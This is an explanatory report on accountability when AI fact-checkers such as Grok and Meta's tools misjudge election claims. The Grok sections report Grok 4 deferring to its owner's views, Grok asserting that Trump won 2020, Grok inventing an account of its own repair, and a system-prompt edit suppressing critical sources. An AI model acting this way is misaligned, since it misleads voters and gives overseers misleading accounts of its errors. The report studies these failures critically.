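# Accountability when an AI fact-checker is wrong during a contested election

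## How AI systems came to judge election claims, and what accountability for an error means

An AI fact-checker is any AI system whose output users or a platform treat as a verdict on whether a claim is true, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. ChatGPT, the AI summaries in Google's search results, and Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to users on the social network X, are general-purpose products. They answer questions about elections because people ask them, and some of the answers are wrong. In a contested election, where candidates, officials or large groups of voters publicly dispute the conduct or the result, a wrong answer can circulate for weeks before there is an official result to check it against. Accountability concerns who explains the error, who corrects it, who pays for the damage, and whether anyone faces a penalty.

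### From a question to a verdict

Suppose a voter reads on X, two days after an election, that a county has "found" 4,000 ballots, and replies "@grok is this true?" Grok usually answers publicly within about a minute. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured a median delay of 59 seconds across 47,899 such queries from January and February 2026.

In that minute the system has to work out what the claim is, find sources, weigh them, write an answer and display it. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, describe nearly the same sequence for purpose-built systems, except that those systems also had to choose which claims to check. On X, users make that choice. An error can enter at any step, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which step failed.

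Users almost always ask only "is this true?", which gives the AI little help in interpreting a post. A post saying that 4,000 ballots were "found" might mean that workers discovered a forgotten box, or only that the county reported a batch it had always expected to count late. If the AI replies "true" because the ballots did turn up, many readers will take that as confirmation of the fraud the post hints at.

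Then the system searches for evidence. The county's own notice may not be online yet, or the search may return an article about a similar episode years ago. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when researchers replaced the documents found by an automatic search with evidence that annotators had marked as correct. The right evidence was already available for those test claims, but it may not exist for a two-day-old story about ballots.

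Weighing the sources is harder still. Guo and colleagues point out that most systems assumed their sources were trustworthy and treated a claim as true when it agreed with what they had retrieved. The researchers therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". The assumption is weakest when a county clerk and a losing candidate give opposite accounts, since a system that counts matching articles will favor whichever account got more coverage.

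Even when an AI system finds good evidence, its answer can misrepresent it by leaving out a date or a note of uncertainty. The answer can also fail to identify the evidence. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% did neither.

How a verdict is displayed affects who sees it and who can notice an error. X puts Grok's reply in the thread, where it stays after the vote count has changed. Google places its summary above the search results, where people read it without having asked for a verdict. A private chat isn't public, so only the user and the operator (the company that runs the system and publishes its output) can notice the error.

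### From newsroom tools to public replies

Fact-checkers built many of the early tools for themselves. The tools saved journalists time, but journalists still did the checking. *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) reports on a panel of developers whose field had been trying out such software since about 2015. Squash, from Duke University, matched a politician's words in a live video to a fact-check that journalists had already published, and displayed it on screen. Full Fact in Britain and Chequeado in Argentina developed software that picked out factual claims, spotted repeats of claims already checked, and looked up relevant statistics. Claim Hunter, from the Spanish site Newtral, monitored the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians.

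Chatbots began judging claims without a journalist involved. From March 2025, X users could tag Grok in a reply and get an answer in the thread. Platforms were cutting back human fact-checking in the same period, and *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, an AFP report in The Star, linked those cuts to users turning to chatbots. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was moving towards corrections by its users, a shift that is part of the background to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

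The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected Grok's posts on X in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, the first days of that war. A classifier based on GPT-4.1 marked nearly 130,000 of the about 450,000 posts as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. The lab did not grade all 130,000, so the study gives no overall error rate. Its evidence of error comes from a handful of cases the lab examined closely.

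One was an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, which reached more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies, some of which contradicted each other within the same minute. Some replies denied the damage, some confirmed it, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. A few cited lettering that does not appear in the video. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Community Notes are corrections that X shows once raters who usually disagree have both found them helpful. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its first recorded appearance, and its replies became more accurate, although some still called the footage real.

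In another case, Grok's replies drew on genuine reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN but wrongly inferred from it that a fake video of collapsing buildings was authentic. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. DFRLab looked at more than 170 replies about the rumour and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

The airport replies improved once people had settled the matter and put the answer in a note the system could find. That heavy dependence on the note is worrying for elections, because in a disputed count it may be weeks before anyone can write one.

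### How many people ask

NPR reported, in a story that MPR News (2025) carried, that neither social media companies nor chatbot makers had shared data on how often people ask about current events, but public posts on X provide a partial count. A September 2026 version of a study by Renault and colleagues, which Wack and Warren cite, counts 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival company's bot, between February and September 2025. In an earlier version, Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?*, such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. On posts that both bots rated, their verdicts agreed 52.6% of the time and directly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. In a contested election, supporters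 of opposing parties could therefore get conflicting verdicts on the same claim.

Most of the public does not yet use chatbots for election information. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were doing so in mid-October 2026. Of that group, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted information on registration, polling places or voting by mail, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey. Those shares equal roughly 6% and 3% of all adults. In Verasight's March 2026 poll, *Views on AI in elections*, about 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check things they have seen or heard, but the question was not limited to elections.

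AI judgments of election claims probably reach more people through search engines than through chatbots. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 4% of Americans said they go first to a chatbot to check news about the midterms, while 37% said they go first to an internet search. Searches now often return AI answers. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

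More people are getting news from AI chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults do so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 57% of those who ever do come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across 48 countries and territories, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the 2026 *Digital News Report*.

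Only 9% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said that verification by an AI bot would make them very or extremely likely to consider information factual. But this stated distrust may do little to protect people from errors. In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

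### What counts as an error

To call a verdict wrong, someone needs a correct answer to compare it with, and tests often use a stand-in.

| Term | Meaning | Election example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | An independently established correct answer | The certified vote total for a county |
| Reference label | A human fact-checker's or expert's rating that a test uses in place of ground truth | A PolitiFact rating of "False" on a candidate's claim about mail ballots |
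| False confirmation | A verdict that a false claim is true | A chatbot confirms that registration has closed when a week remains |
| False debunking | A verdict that a true claim or genuine image is false | A chatbot calls a real photograph of a polling-place queue AI-generated |
| Abstention | Declining to give a verdict, or sending the user to an official source instead | A chatbot names no winner in a close race and links to the state's results page |

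When a test reports a model's "accuracy", it measures agreement with reference labels, which can differ from the truth. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* scored 15 language models on how well they predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. On 188 posts that three hired fact-checkers rated for Renault and colleagues, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A good part of what looks like machine error on such posts may be ordinary disagreement about hard cases.

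AI fact-checkers have as much opportunity to reject true claims as to confirm false ones, though public worry centres on the latter. Of the 24,439 posts in Wack and Warren's sample to which Grok responded, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge only 2.1%. These figures describe the verdicts users received and include no independent check of their accuracy. The low rate of abstention is still a bad sign for elections, where "nobody knows yet" is often the correct answer for a time.

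### Rules, counts and judgments

A public rule already settles some election claims, such as those about the deadline for returning a mail ballot. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) explains that the state election office is the authority on this deadline because it both publishes and administers it. Uncertainty therefore doesn't excuse mistakes like the wrong ballot deadlines Grok gave in 2024.

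Other claims depend on a count still under way. "Candidate A has won" has no ground truth while the uncounted ballots outnumber the lead. The right verdict is "undecided", with the time and the state of the count attached. Ground truth arrives with certification, the official act that makes the result final after officials have reviewed the count. A chatbot that names the eventual winner too early has made a lucky guess, and a later comparison with the certified result would wrongly score it as correct. Nor does certification persuade everyone. In AP-NORC's poll 34% of adults trusted government certifications a great deal or quite a bit as a source on the midterm outcome, and 32% trusted them only a little or not at all. (For AI-powered search results the first figure was 15%.)

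Whether an election was fair is a judgment that no official body can settle. Guo and colleagues class opinions as uncheckable. But people usually base a charge of unfairness on claims that can be checked, such as that a polling place closed early or that officials kept observers out of the counting room. A useful reply covers whether those claims are true and leaves the conclusion about fairness to the reader. Rating the whole charge "true" or "false" goes beyond what the evidence can show.

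Real posts combine different kinds of claims. For example, "They stole it by counting late ballots" involves a rule about when ballots must arrive, the number of late ballots counted, and an accusation of theft. A single verdict on the whole sentence will usually be wrong about some part of it.

### Who owes what after an error

Accountability for an error has four parts: explaining it, correcting it for the people who saw it, compensating those harmed, and facing a sanction. An operator can easily do some of these without the others, and can even repair its system without telling the voters it misinformed.

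Several parties might share accountability for an error: the developer that trained the model, the operator, the data suppliers, the platform that displays the verdict, the person who spreads it, and public officials. One company may fill more than one role. xAI both develops and operates Grok, while Perplexity runs a bot whose replies appear on a platform it does not control.

An explanation of an error has to identify the step that failed. This requires the original question, the documents the system retrieved and the version of the model, which the operator normally has on record. The developer may have to explain the model's behaviour, and a data supplier, such as a news publisher or a search index, may have to explain a false source. Asking the chatbot why it erred is a poor substitute, because its answer can convince the reader without reflecting how the system reached its verdict.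 Guo and colleagues call the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness. Much research has also offered little retrieved evidence to inspect. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, cites an analysis in which only 31% of papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

A correction does little good unless it reaches the people who saw the error. The platform can attach one to a public reply, but only the operator can trace the users of a private chat. Anyone who shared a screenshot of the verdict should post a correction for their own followers, and election officials can help by publishing the right information early, where both voters and search systems will find it. Correcting errors quickly is difficult. X displayed a Community Note on a minority of the posts that users asked Grok about, and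 Wack and Warren found that the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. The notes corrected the original post, so a false reply from Grok could stay in the thread below it.

To get compensation, a victim must show a loss and trace it to the error. A candidate whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has an identifiable injury, and might seek compensation from the operator, the developer, the platform or a person who repeated the accusation. A voter who stayed home because of a wrong deadline has lost the chance to vote, which has no market price, and may never learn that the deadline was wrong.

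A sanction does not require an individual victim. A regulator might fine an operator, a platform might suspend an account that keeps spreading a false verdict, and voters can remove an official who does the same. But if a government whose own members are on the ballot decides which verdicts were false, penalties for error can lead to government capture, in which the government controls the fact-checker's verdicts for its own benefit.

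## Grok's errors on ballot deadlines, protest footage and the 2020 result

### Ballot deadlines, July and August 2024

Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok that made it look too late for the Democrats to replace him. "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election," Grok had written, naming Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The deadline for putting presidential candidates' names on the ballot had not passed in any of the nine states, so Kamala Harris had time to take Biden's place.

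Only paying subscribers to X could use Grok then, and a disclaimer asked them to verify its answers. But users posted screenshots of the error on several platforms, and it reached millions of people. That estimate comes from a letter to Elon Musk, the owner of X and xAI, from five secretaries of state, the top election officials in their states (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Minnesota's officials had learned of the error from people who asked them to check the screenshots, according to a Guardian report reprinted in the Taipei Times.

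The secretaries and their national association first complained to the company directly. Staff for Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, got the reply "Busy now, please check back later," according to Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot now directs election queries to Vote.gov*. The Decoder's *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov* (2024) reports that Simon called the company "dismissive and detached". Grok kept giving the false answer until the end of the month.

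| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since the error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Grok gives the false answer | 0 |
| 31 July | X corrects it | 10 |
| 5 August | Five secretaries of state write to Musk | 15 |
| 21 August | X tells Minnesota that Grok now refers election questions to Vote.gov | 31 |

The correction came five days before the letter, so the earlier complaints may have prompted it, but the letter could not have. By then the secretaries wanted to prevent further errors. The wrong deadlines would not have stopped anyone from voting, but Simon worried that Grok might next be wrong about where or when to vote. The letter asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. X instead sent them to Vote.gov, a federal site. The five secretaries welcomed the change and called both sites trustworthy.

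*Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024) says X waited ten days to correct Grok "even after it learned" that the information was false. But according to the dates in the letter, Grok gave the answer for only ten days in total, so the delay after X heard about it was probably a little shorter. Correcting Grok also did nothing for people who had only seen a screenshot of the answer.

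X said little about the errors, so outsiders had to guess at the cause. Wifredo Fernandez, its head of government affairs, wrote to the secretaries that the company would "stand ready to respond to any additional concerns". Fernando (2024) reports in *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok* that X did not answer a request for comment from the Associated Press. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, pointed out that Grok draws on popular posts on X, which can make its answers less accurate.

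The officials had little leverage besides publicity. Only five of the nine states signed the letter, and the signatories cited no law and threatened no penalty. They quoted Musk's 2022 statement that the platform "needs to become by far the most accurate source of information" and pointed out that OpenAI was already sending ChatGPT users to CanIVote.org. The comparison with a competitor may have helped, and the request was easy to grant. Some of the secretaries may have had powers under state law that they chose not to mention. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), the United States still had nothing at the federal level comparable to the European Union's rules on chatbot misinformation in May 2026. X could probably have ignored the letter without legal consequences, whereas a German court later issued an injunction against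 xAI. Simon concluded that calling out misinformation early and often can force a response.

### "No Kings" footage, October 2025

On 18 October 2025, MSNBC showed aerial footage of a packed Boston Common during the "No Kings" rallies, a day of nationwide protests against President Donald Trump. Grok repeatedly and wrongly told X users that the footage was from 2017. No votes were at stake, but the size of the crowd was a partisan dispute, much like a contested vote count.

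Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, of the BBC's verification team, traced the claim to a proposed Community Note. X's raters had not approved the note, and X labelled it as the work of an "experimental AI contributor". None of the note's three links supported the claim about the footage. During the Israel-Iran war, Grok's replies about the fake airport video had improved once it had a published note to cite. In the Boston case, Grok seems to have relied on a draft in much the same way, without accounting for its lack of approval.

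People then shared screenshots of Grok's answers and the draft note as proof that protesters and broadcasters were lying about the turnout. One popular post called the broadcast "the biggest FRAUD in American history". But the draft note in that post, reproduced in Thompson's fact check for Lead Stories (2025), said that tens of thousands of people had attended the rally.

On 19 October Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025) describes Grok's answers as the basis for many such posts by politicians, while PolitiFact (2025) says only that Grok "might have contributed". PolitiFact's wording fits the evidence better. Several of the posts showed the draft note, so the people who posted them could have picked up the error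 without asking Grok, and nobody has established where Cruz got it.

Human fact-checkers used ordinary methods to establish when the footage was filmed. PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC aired the footage at about 11:35 a.m. on the day of the rally, and found similar views from four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire. Copeland and colleagues searched for frames from the video and found no copies older than the protest. Thompson compared landmarks and showed that a large 2017 counter-protest had filled a different part of the park.

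Grok's error lasted about two days. Copeland and colleagues reported the correction in an entry timestamped less than 43 hours after MSNBC's broadcast, and noted that Grok now cited a BBC journalist's post as its source. They asked xAI why Grok had made the claim but reported no answer that day. By 21 October Cruz's post was gone from his account. According to That's Nonsense, he had issued no correction, so his followers had no particular reason to find out that the claim was false.

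Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told the BBC that chatbots are trained to be helpful and produce a plausible answer even when there is too little information about a new event to support one. Grok has made similar mistakes with other new footage. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* describes one, and says Grok also insisted a genuine photograph from the scene in Glasgow was AI-generated.

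### The 2020 result, November 2025

In November 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that Grok's replies to users included the false claim that Trump had won the 2020 presidential election. Lack of information cannot explain this error, because certification had settled Joe Biden's victory almost five years earlier.

*Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* (Claridge, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok wrote, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election." Grok cited "unexplained vote spikes", breaches in the handling of mail ballots, and partial audits that had found discrepancies, and concluded that these called the certified results in key states into question. Sudden jumps in a vote count usually have an ordinary explanation, such as a large county reporting a batch of ballots all at once. For a reader who did not know this, the specific-sounding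 evidence would have made the reply more persuasive and more harmful than a bare assertion.

By 13 November, when Claridge's article appeared in the Scottish magazine Holyrood, Grok was again answering that Biden had won, and listing sources. Claridge does not date the first false reply or say how many people saw it, so the delay and reach cannot be worked out from the article, unlike those for the ballot deadline error.

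Claridge contacted xAI for comment, but the article includes no reply. It does include an explanation from Grok, which called the claim "a brief glitch or anomaly" and said that xAI had "patched this quickly". Grok also suggested that users can trick a chatbot into repeating misinformation, for example by telling it to ignore the facts, and that conspiracy theories spread fast on X. This is all plausible, but Grok has no obvious access to xAI's repair records. Without the full exchange and the instructions in force at the time, outsiders cannot tell whether a user steered Grok towards the claim or Grok produced it in response to a neutral question.

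### What an operator can change

An operator can change a chatbot's answers without training a new model. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator's software puts in front of every user's question. Adding one sentence to it can affect answers across the whole service almost at once. Users usually don't see the prompt unless the operator publishes it.

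The operator also decides what the model can retrieve. xAI could keep unapproved Community Notes out of the material that Grok searches, which would have removed the apparent source of the Boston error. An operator can also add good sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles deadlines and polling locations with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. Such a feed works well for questions with an official answer, but it would not help with a video of a crowd.

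A fixed referral sends people to an official source regardless of the model's answer. X's referral in 2024 depended on a question containing election-related terms. Fernando (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* that Grok first recommended Vote.gov for reliable, current information on the "2024 U.S. Elections", then answered the question as before. A wrong answer could still appear under the link, and the referral could miss users who asked "is this true?" under a post without using an election term. Fernando adds that the change did not seem to address the misleading images of candidates that people were making with Grok.

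There are good reasons to doubt that this remedy lasted. The notice referred only to the 2024 elections, so it would have needed new wording for any later contest, such as the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Grok also became a much bigger product. Deutsche Welle's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025) notes that xAI opened it to non-paying X users in December 2024. The public replies that users now treat as fact-checks came a few months later. In any case, a link to local election offices would have done little about Grok's errors on the "No Kings" footage or the 2020 result.

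It is unclear whether Grok still shows some version of the notice. States United tested how often AI systems refer voters to official sites, but it covered only ChatGPT and Google's AI answers. Its results show that referrals can disappear without anyone deciding to stop helping voters. Google's summaries mentioned a state election site 55.6% of the time until early February 2026, when Google began replacing the summaries with lists of links, and none of the responses with those lists mentioned a state election site. X's promise to the secretaries had no end date and no reporting requirement, so they would have had to keep checking Grok themselves.

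### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

The system prompt gives an owner the most direct control over a fact-checker's verdicts, and the record for Grok is unusually detailed. In February 2025 users noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An instruction to discard evidence about two named people before weighing it is a very serious change to a system that people use to check political claims.

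Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, also quotes him as saying that "Elon was not involved at any point". Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because xAI let users read Grok's instructions. He had a point, since that was how users found the line. But one employee had also been able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner and the sitting president, apparently without anyone else reviewing the change.

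Another incident began on 14 May, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said this broke its internal policies. The company promised more this time, saying it would publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that a review process already existed and that whoever made the change had bypassed it. xAI was responsible for that process, although calling the change unauthorised puts the blame on one person.

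The changes that xAI did authorise probably matter more. In June a user complained about Grok's answer that right-wing political violence in the United States tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok now answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the newspaper investigation that reconstructed this sequence. Fortune (2025) reported that week that xAI had also told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased.

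On another occasion, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The Times asked Grok 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC, repeating them under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, which helps to separate the effect of the instructions from that of other changes to the product. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses without these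 instructions gave more neutral answers. Grok's owner could therefore shift its political answers, but only clumsily. But the questions came from a survey of political attitudes, so the test doesn't show how Grok's verdicts on factual claims about elections changed.

xAI says that it aims for political neutrality and a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, and Musk presents his changes as corrections to a system that had absorbed the bias of its sources. Every operator has to write some instructions, and telling a model to be skeptical of news reports is not absurd in itself. For election claims it carries a particular risk, because news reports are one of the main ways a chatbot learns what officials have counted and certified. Claridge does not connect the replies about 2020 to any instruction, and they may have had another cause.

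Within two months of xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts, the public copy appeared to be incomplete. An update that went live late on 7 July led Grok to post antisemitic remarks and praise Hitler, and it stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI apologised and gave its fullest public explanation of any of these incidents. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company blamed outdated code that had brought old instructions back into use, and named the lines responsible after running experiments. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, could not find that line in the prompts xAI had published. The company was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating this. Until that happens, anyone who relies on the published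 prompts to work out why Grok gave a wrong verdict could be reading the wrong instructions.

Grok could also defer to its owner without being instructed to. In mid-July xAI acknowledged that when users asked the new Grok 4 model what it thought, the model sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI then added another line to the system prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

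## Meta's false label on a real photograph of Donald Trump in 2024

Grok's errors mostly involved bad sources or too few sources. In July 2024, by contrast, Meta started from a correct human fact-check but still wrongly debunked a real photograph of Donald Trump.

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed Trump raising his fist as Secret Service agents helped him off the stage. By the next day people on Threads, Meta's social network, were sharing an altered copy in which the agents smiled, and some offered it as proof that the shooting was staged. *Image that appears to show Secret Service agents smiling* (Tuquero, 2024) reported on 15 July that the agents were not smiling in Vucci's original. USA Today also exposed the fake that day, according to PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump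 Assassination Photo As Fake* (2024).

Meta labelled the fake, but some people who shared the real photograph then got the same warning. The notice said that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the photo and found it altered to mislead. AllSides (2024) describes screenshots that spread on X, including one from the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk. It showed an Instagram warning that credited the fact-checking teams of USA Today and the news agency AFP. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever admitted the mistake on 29 July.

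### How the label reached the real photograph

In Meta's fact-checking programme, outside organisations investigated posts and rated their accuracy. When they rated a post false, Meta reduced its reach, attached a warning that linked to the fact-checker's article, and notified people who had shared the post. Fact-checkers could not rate every copy by hand, so Meta used AI to "fan out" each fact-check to similar content (Poynter, 2025). This matching system was itself an AI fact-checker, since Meta published its output as a verdict.

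Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president for global policy, gave the company's explanation in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024). He wrote that the technology looks for content that is "the same or almost exactly the same" as content fact-checkers have rated. The real and doctored photographs differed only subtly, so the system treated them as the same picture.

Kaplan did not name the algorithm, but a common method for finding near-duplicate images is perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short fingerprint. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from Britain's communications regulator, works through a simple version:

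1. Software converts the image to grey and shrinks it.
2. It divides the image into a grid of five by five squares and averages the brightness within each square.
3. It writes 1 for a square that is brighter than the average of all the squares, and 0 for a darker one. The 25 digits form the fingerprint.
4. It compares this fingerprint with the stored fingerprint of a known image and counts the positions where the digits differ. This count is the distance between the two images.
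5. If the distance is no greater than a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software declares a match.

People often crop, compress and caption the images they share, so a matching system has to tolerate small changes. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work, because changing one pixel produces a completely different code.

Suppose the doctored photograph has the fingerprint that Ofcom uses as its example. The other fingerprints in this table are invented to show what could happen.

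| Image | Fingerprint | Distance from the doctored photo |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored photo, as rated | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| Doctored photo, saved at lower quality | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11010 | 1 |
| Doctored photo with a caption across the top | 11101 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 3 |
| Genuine photo | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011 | 1 |
| Unrelated photo | 10010 00110 11000 10101 01110 | 13 |

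With a threshold of 3, the system labels both re-uploads of the fake and ignores the unrelated picture, but it also labels the genuine photo. With a threshold of 1, it misses the captioned fake and still labels the genuine photo. The system leaves the genuine photo unlabeled only at a threshold of 0, where it misses both re-uploads.

No threshold can separate the genuine photo from all the fake's copies in this example, because the genuine photo is closer to the fake than one of those copies is. To a human viewer, the smiles alone made the event look staged, but changing a few mouths hardly affects the average brightness of a large square. A caption bar can change several squares at once. Ofcom notes that hashing compares whole images and cannot pick out a component within them.

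Real systems use longer fingerprints. PDQ, which Meta developed to detect child sexual abuse material, produces 256 digits, and its specification recommends treating two images as a match if 31 or fewer digits (about 12%) differ, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. A longer fingerprint can register smaller edits, but most of these methods still shrink the image first and lose fine detail. Only a test would show whether PDQ would have confused these two photographs, and Meta may have used a different method.

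Ofcom points out that the right threshold depends on the use, since an operator may prefer to miss some copies to make fewer false matches. Doctored photographs call for extra caution because the fake nearly always looks very much like a genuine original. A useful safeguard would be to store the original's fingerprint too, and have a person review any image that matches both. Meta could have done this on the day fact-checkers rated the fake, because they had already identified Vucci's original.

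### The chatbot that denied the shooting

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, failed separately. Kaplan explained that a chatbot's training data ends before a breaking event, and that the first reports are full of confusion and conspiracy theories. Meta therefore programmed the chatbot to respond to questions about the shooting with a generic reply that it could not provide information.

This abstention was reasonable for the first hours, but Meta left it in place long after the basic facts were clear. Kaplan conceded that the company should have updated the answers sooner. A better rule would have let the chatbot confirm that someone had shot at Trump, which people had seen on video, while declining to speculate about the motive or an accomplice.

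The block also sometimes failed. In what Kaplan called "a small number of cases", the chatbot gave wrong answers, including that the shooting had not happened. When one user asked why it had detailed information about Kamala Harris's campaign but not about the assassination attempt, the chatbot replied that the attempt was "a fictional event" and that Harris's campaign was real, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rails against Big Tech censoring information about assassination attempt*. In another exchange, it said there "was no real assassination attempt on Donald Trump", and added that it strives to be accurate but sometimes makes mistakes.

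Kaplan attributed these answers to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods, which he called an industry-wide problem. Old training data cannot fully explain them, because Harris's campaign began eight days after the shooting, and a model trained only on data from before the shooting should have lacked information about both events. The chatbot may have had newer information about Harris, or its answer may simply have followed the user's premise and included a made-up reason for the gap. Kaplan did not say why the block failed in these cases.

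Telling readers that the shooting was fictional gives them the same falsehood that the doctored photograph was spreading, while readers who get a refusal can look elsewhere.

### Explanations, apologies and letters from Congress

Meta explained the label much faster and more clearly than xAI explained Grok's ballot deadlines. Lever admitted the mistake in replies to conservative influencers on X, according to DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024). "This has been fixed and we apologize for the mistake," she wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta says it mistakenly fact-checked image of Trump raising his fist*. Kaplan gave a longer account within days. Trump said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also phoned him to apologise, according to Fortune (2024).

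The correction is harder to assess because Lever said only that the label had appeared on the real photo "in some cases", and Kaplan gave no count of the posts, no start date and no figure for lost reach. The fact-checks appeared on 15 July and Meta admitted the error on 29 July, so it could have lasted from a few hours to two weeks. Neither Lever nor Kaplan mentioned notifying people who had seen the false warning, although Meta already had a system for notifying people who shared false posts.

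By then Trump and his son were using the errors to argue that the election was unfair. On 30 July Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google" and accused the companies of trying to rig the election, PolitiFact reported. He complained that Google's search suggestions left out the shooting. Donald Trump Jr. wrote that Big Tech was interfering to help Harris.

Kaplan answered that neither problem "was the result of bias", though he understood why people might think so. His explanation is convincing for the label. Matching software of this kind compares patterns of light and dark and would make the same mistake with a doctored picture of Harris. Sabotage is also unlikely because the fact-check that set off the error had helped Trump, by debunking a fake that people were using to claim he had staged an attempt on his own life.

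The chatbot is a less clear-cut case because Meta chose to keep it silent. Meta may have acted only out of caution, but the chatbot would discuss one candidate's campaign and not the biggest event in the other's. To test for bias properly, outsiders would need the list of topics Meta had blocked and a sample of wrongly labelled posts about both parties, neither of which Kaplan published.

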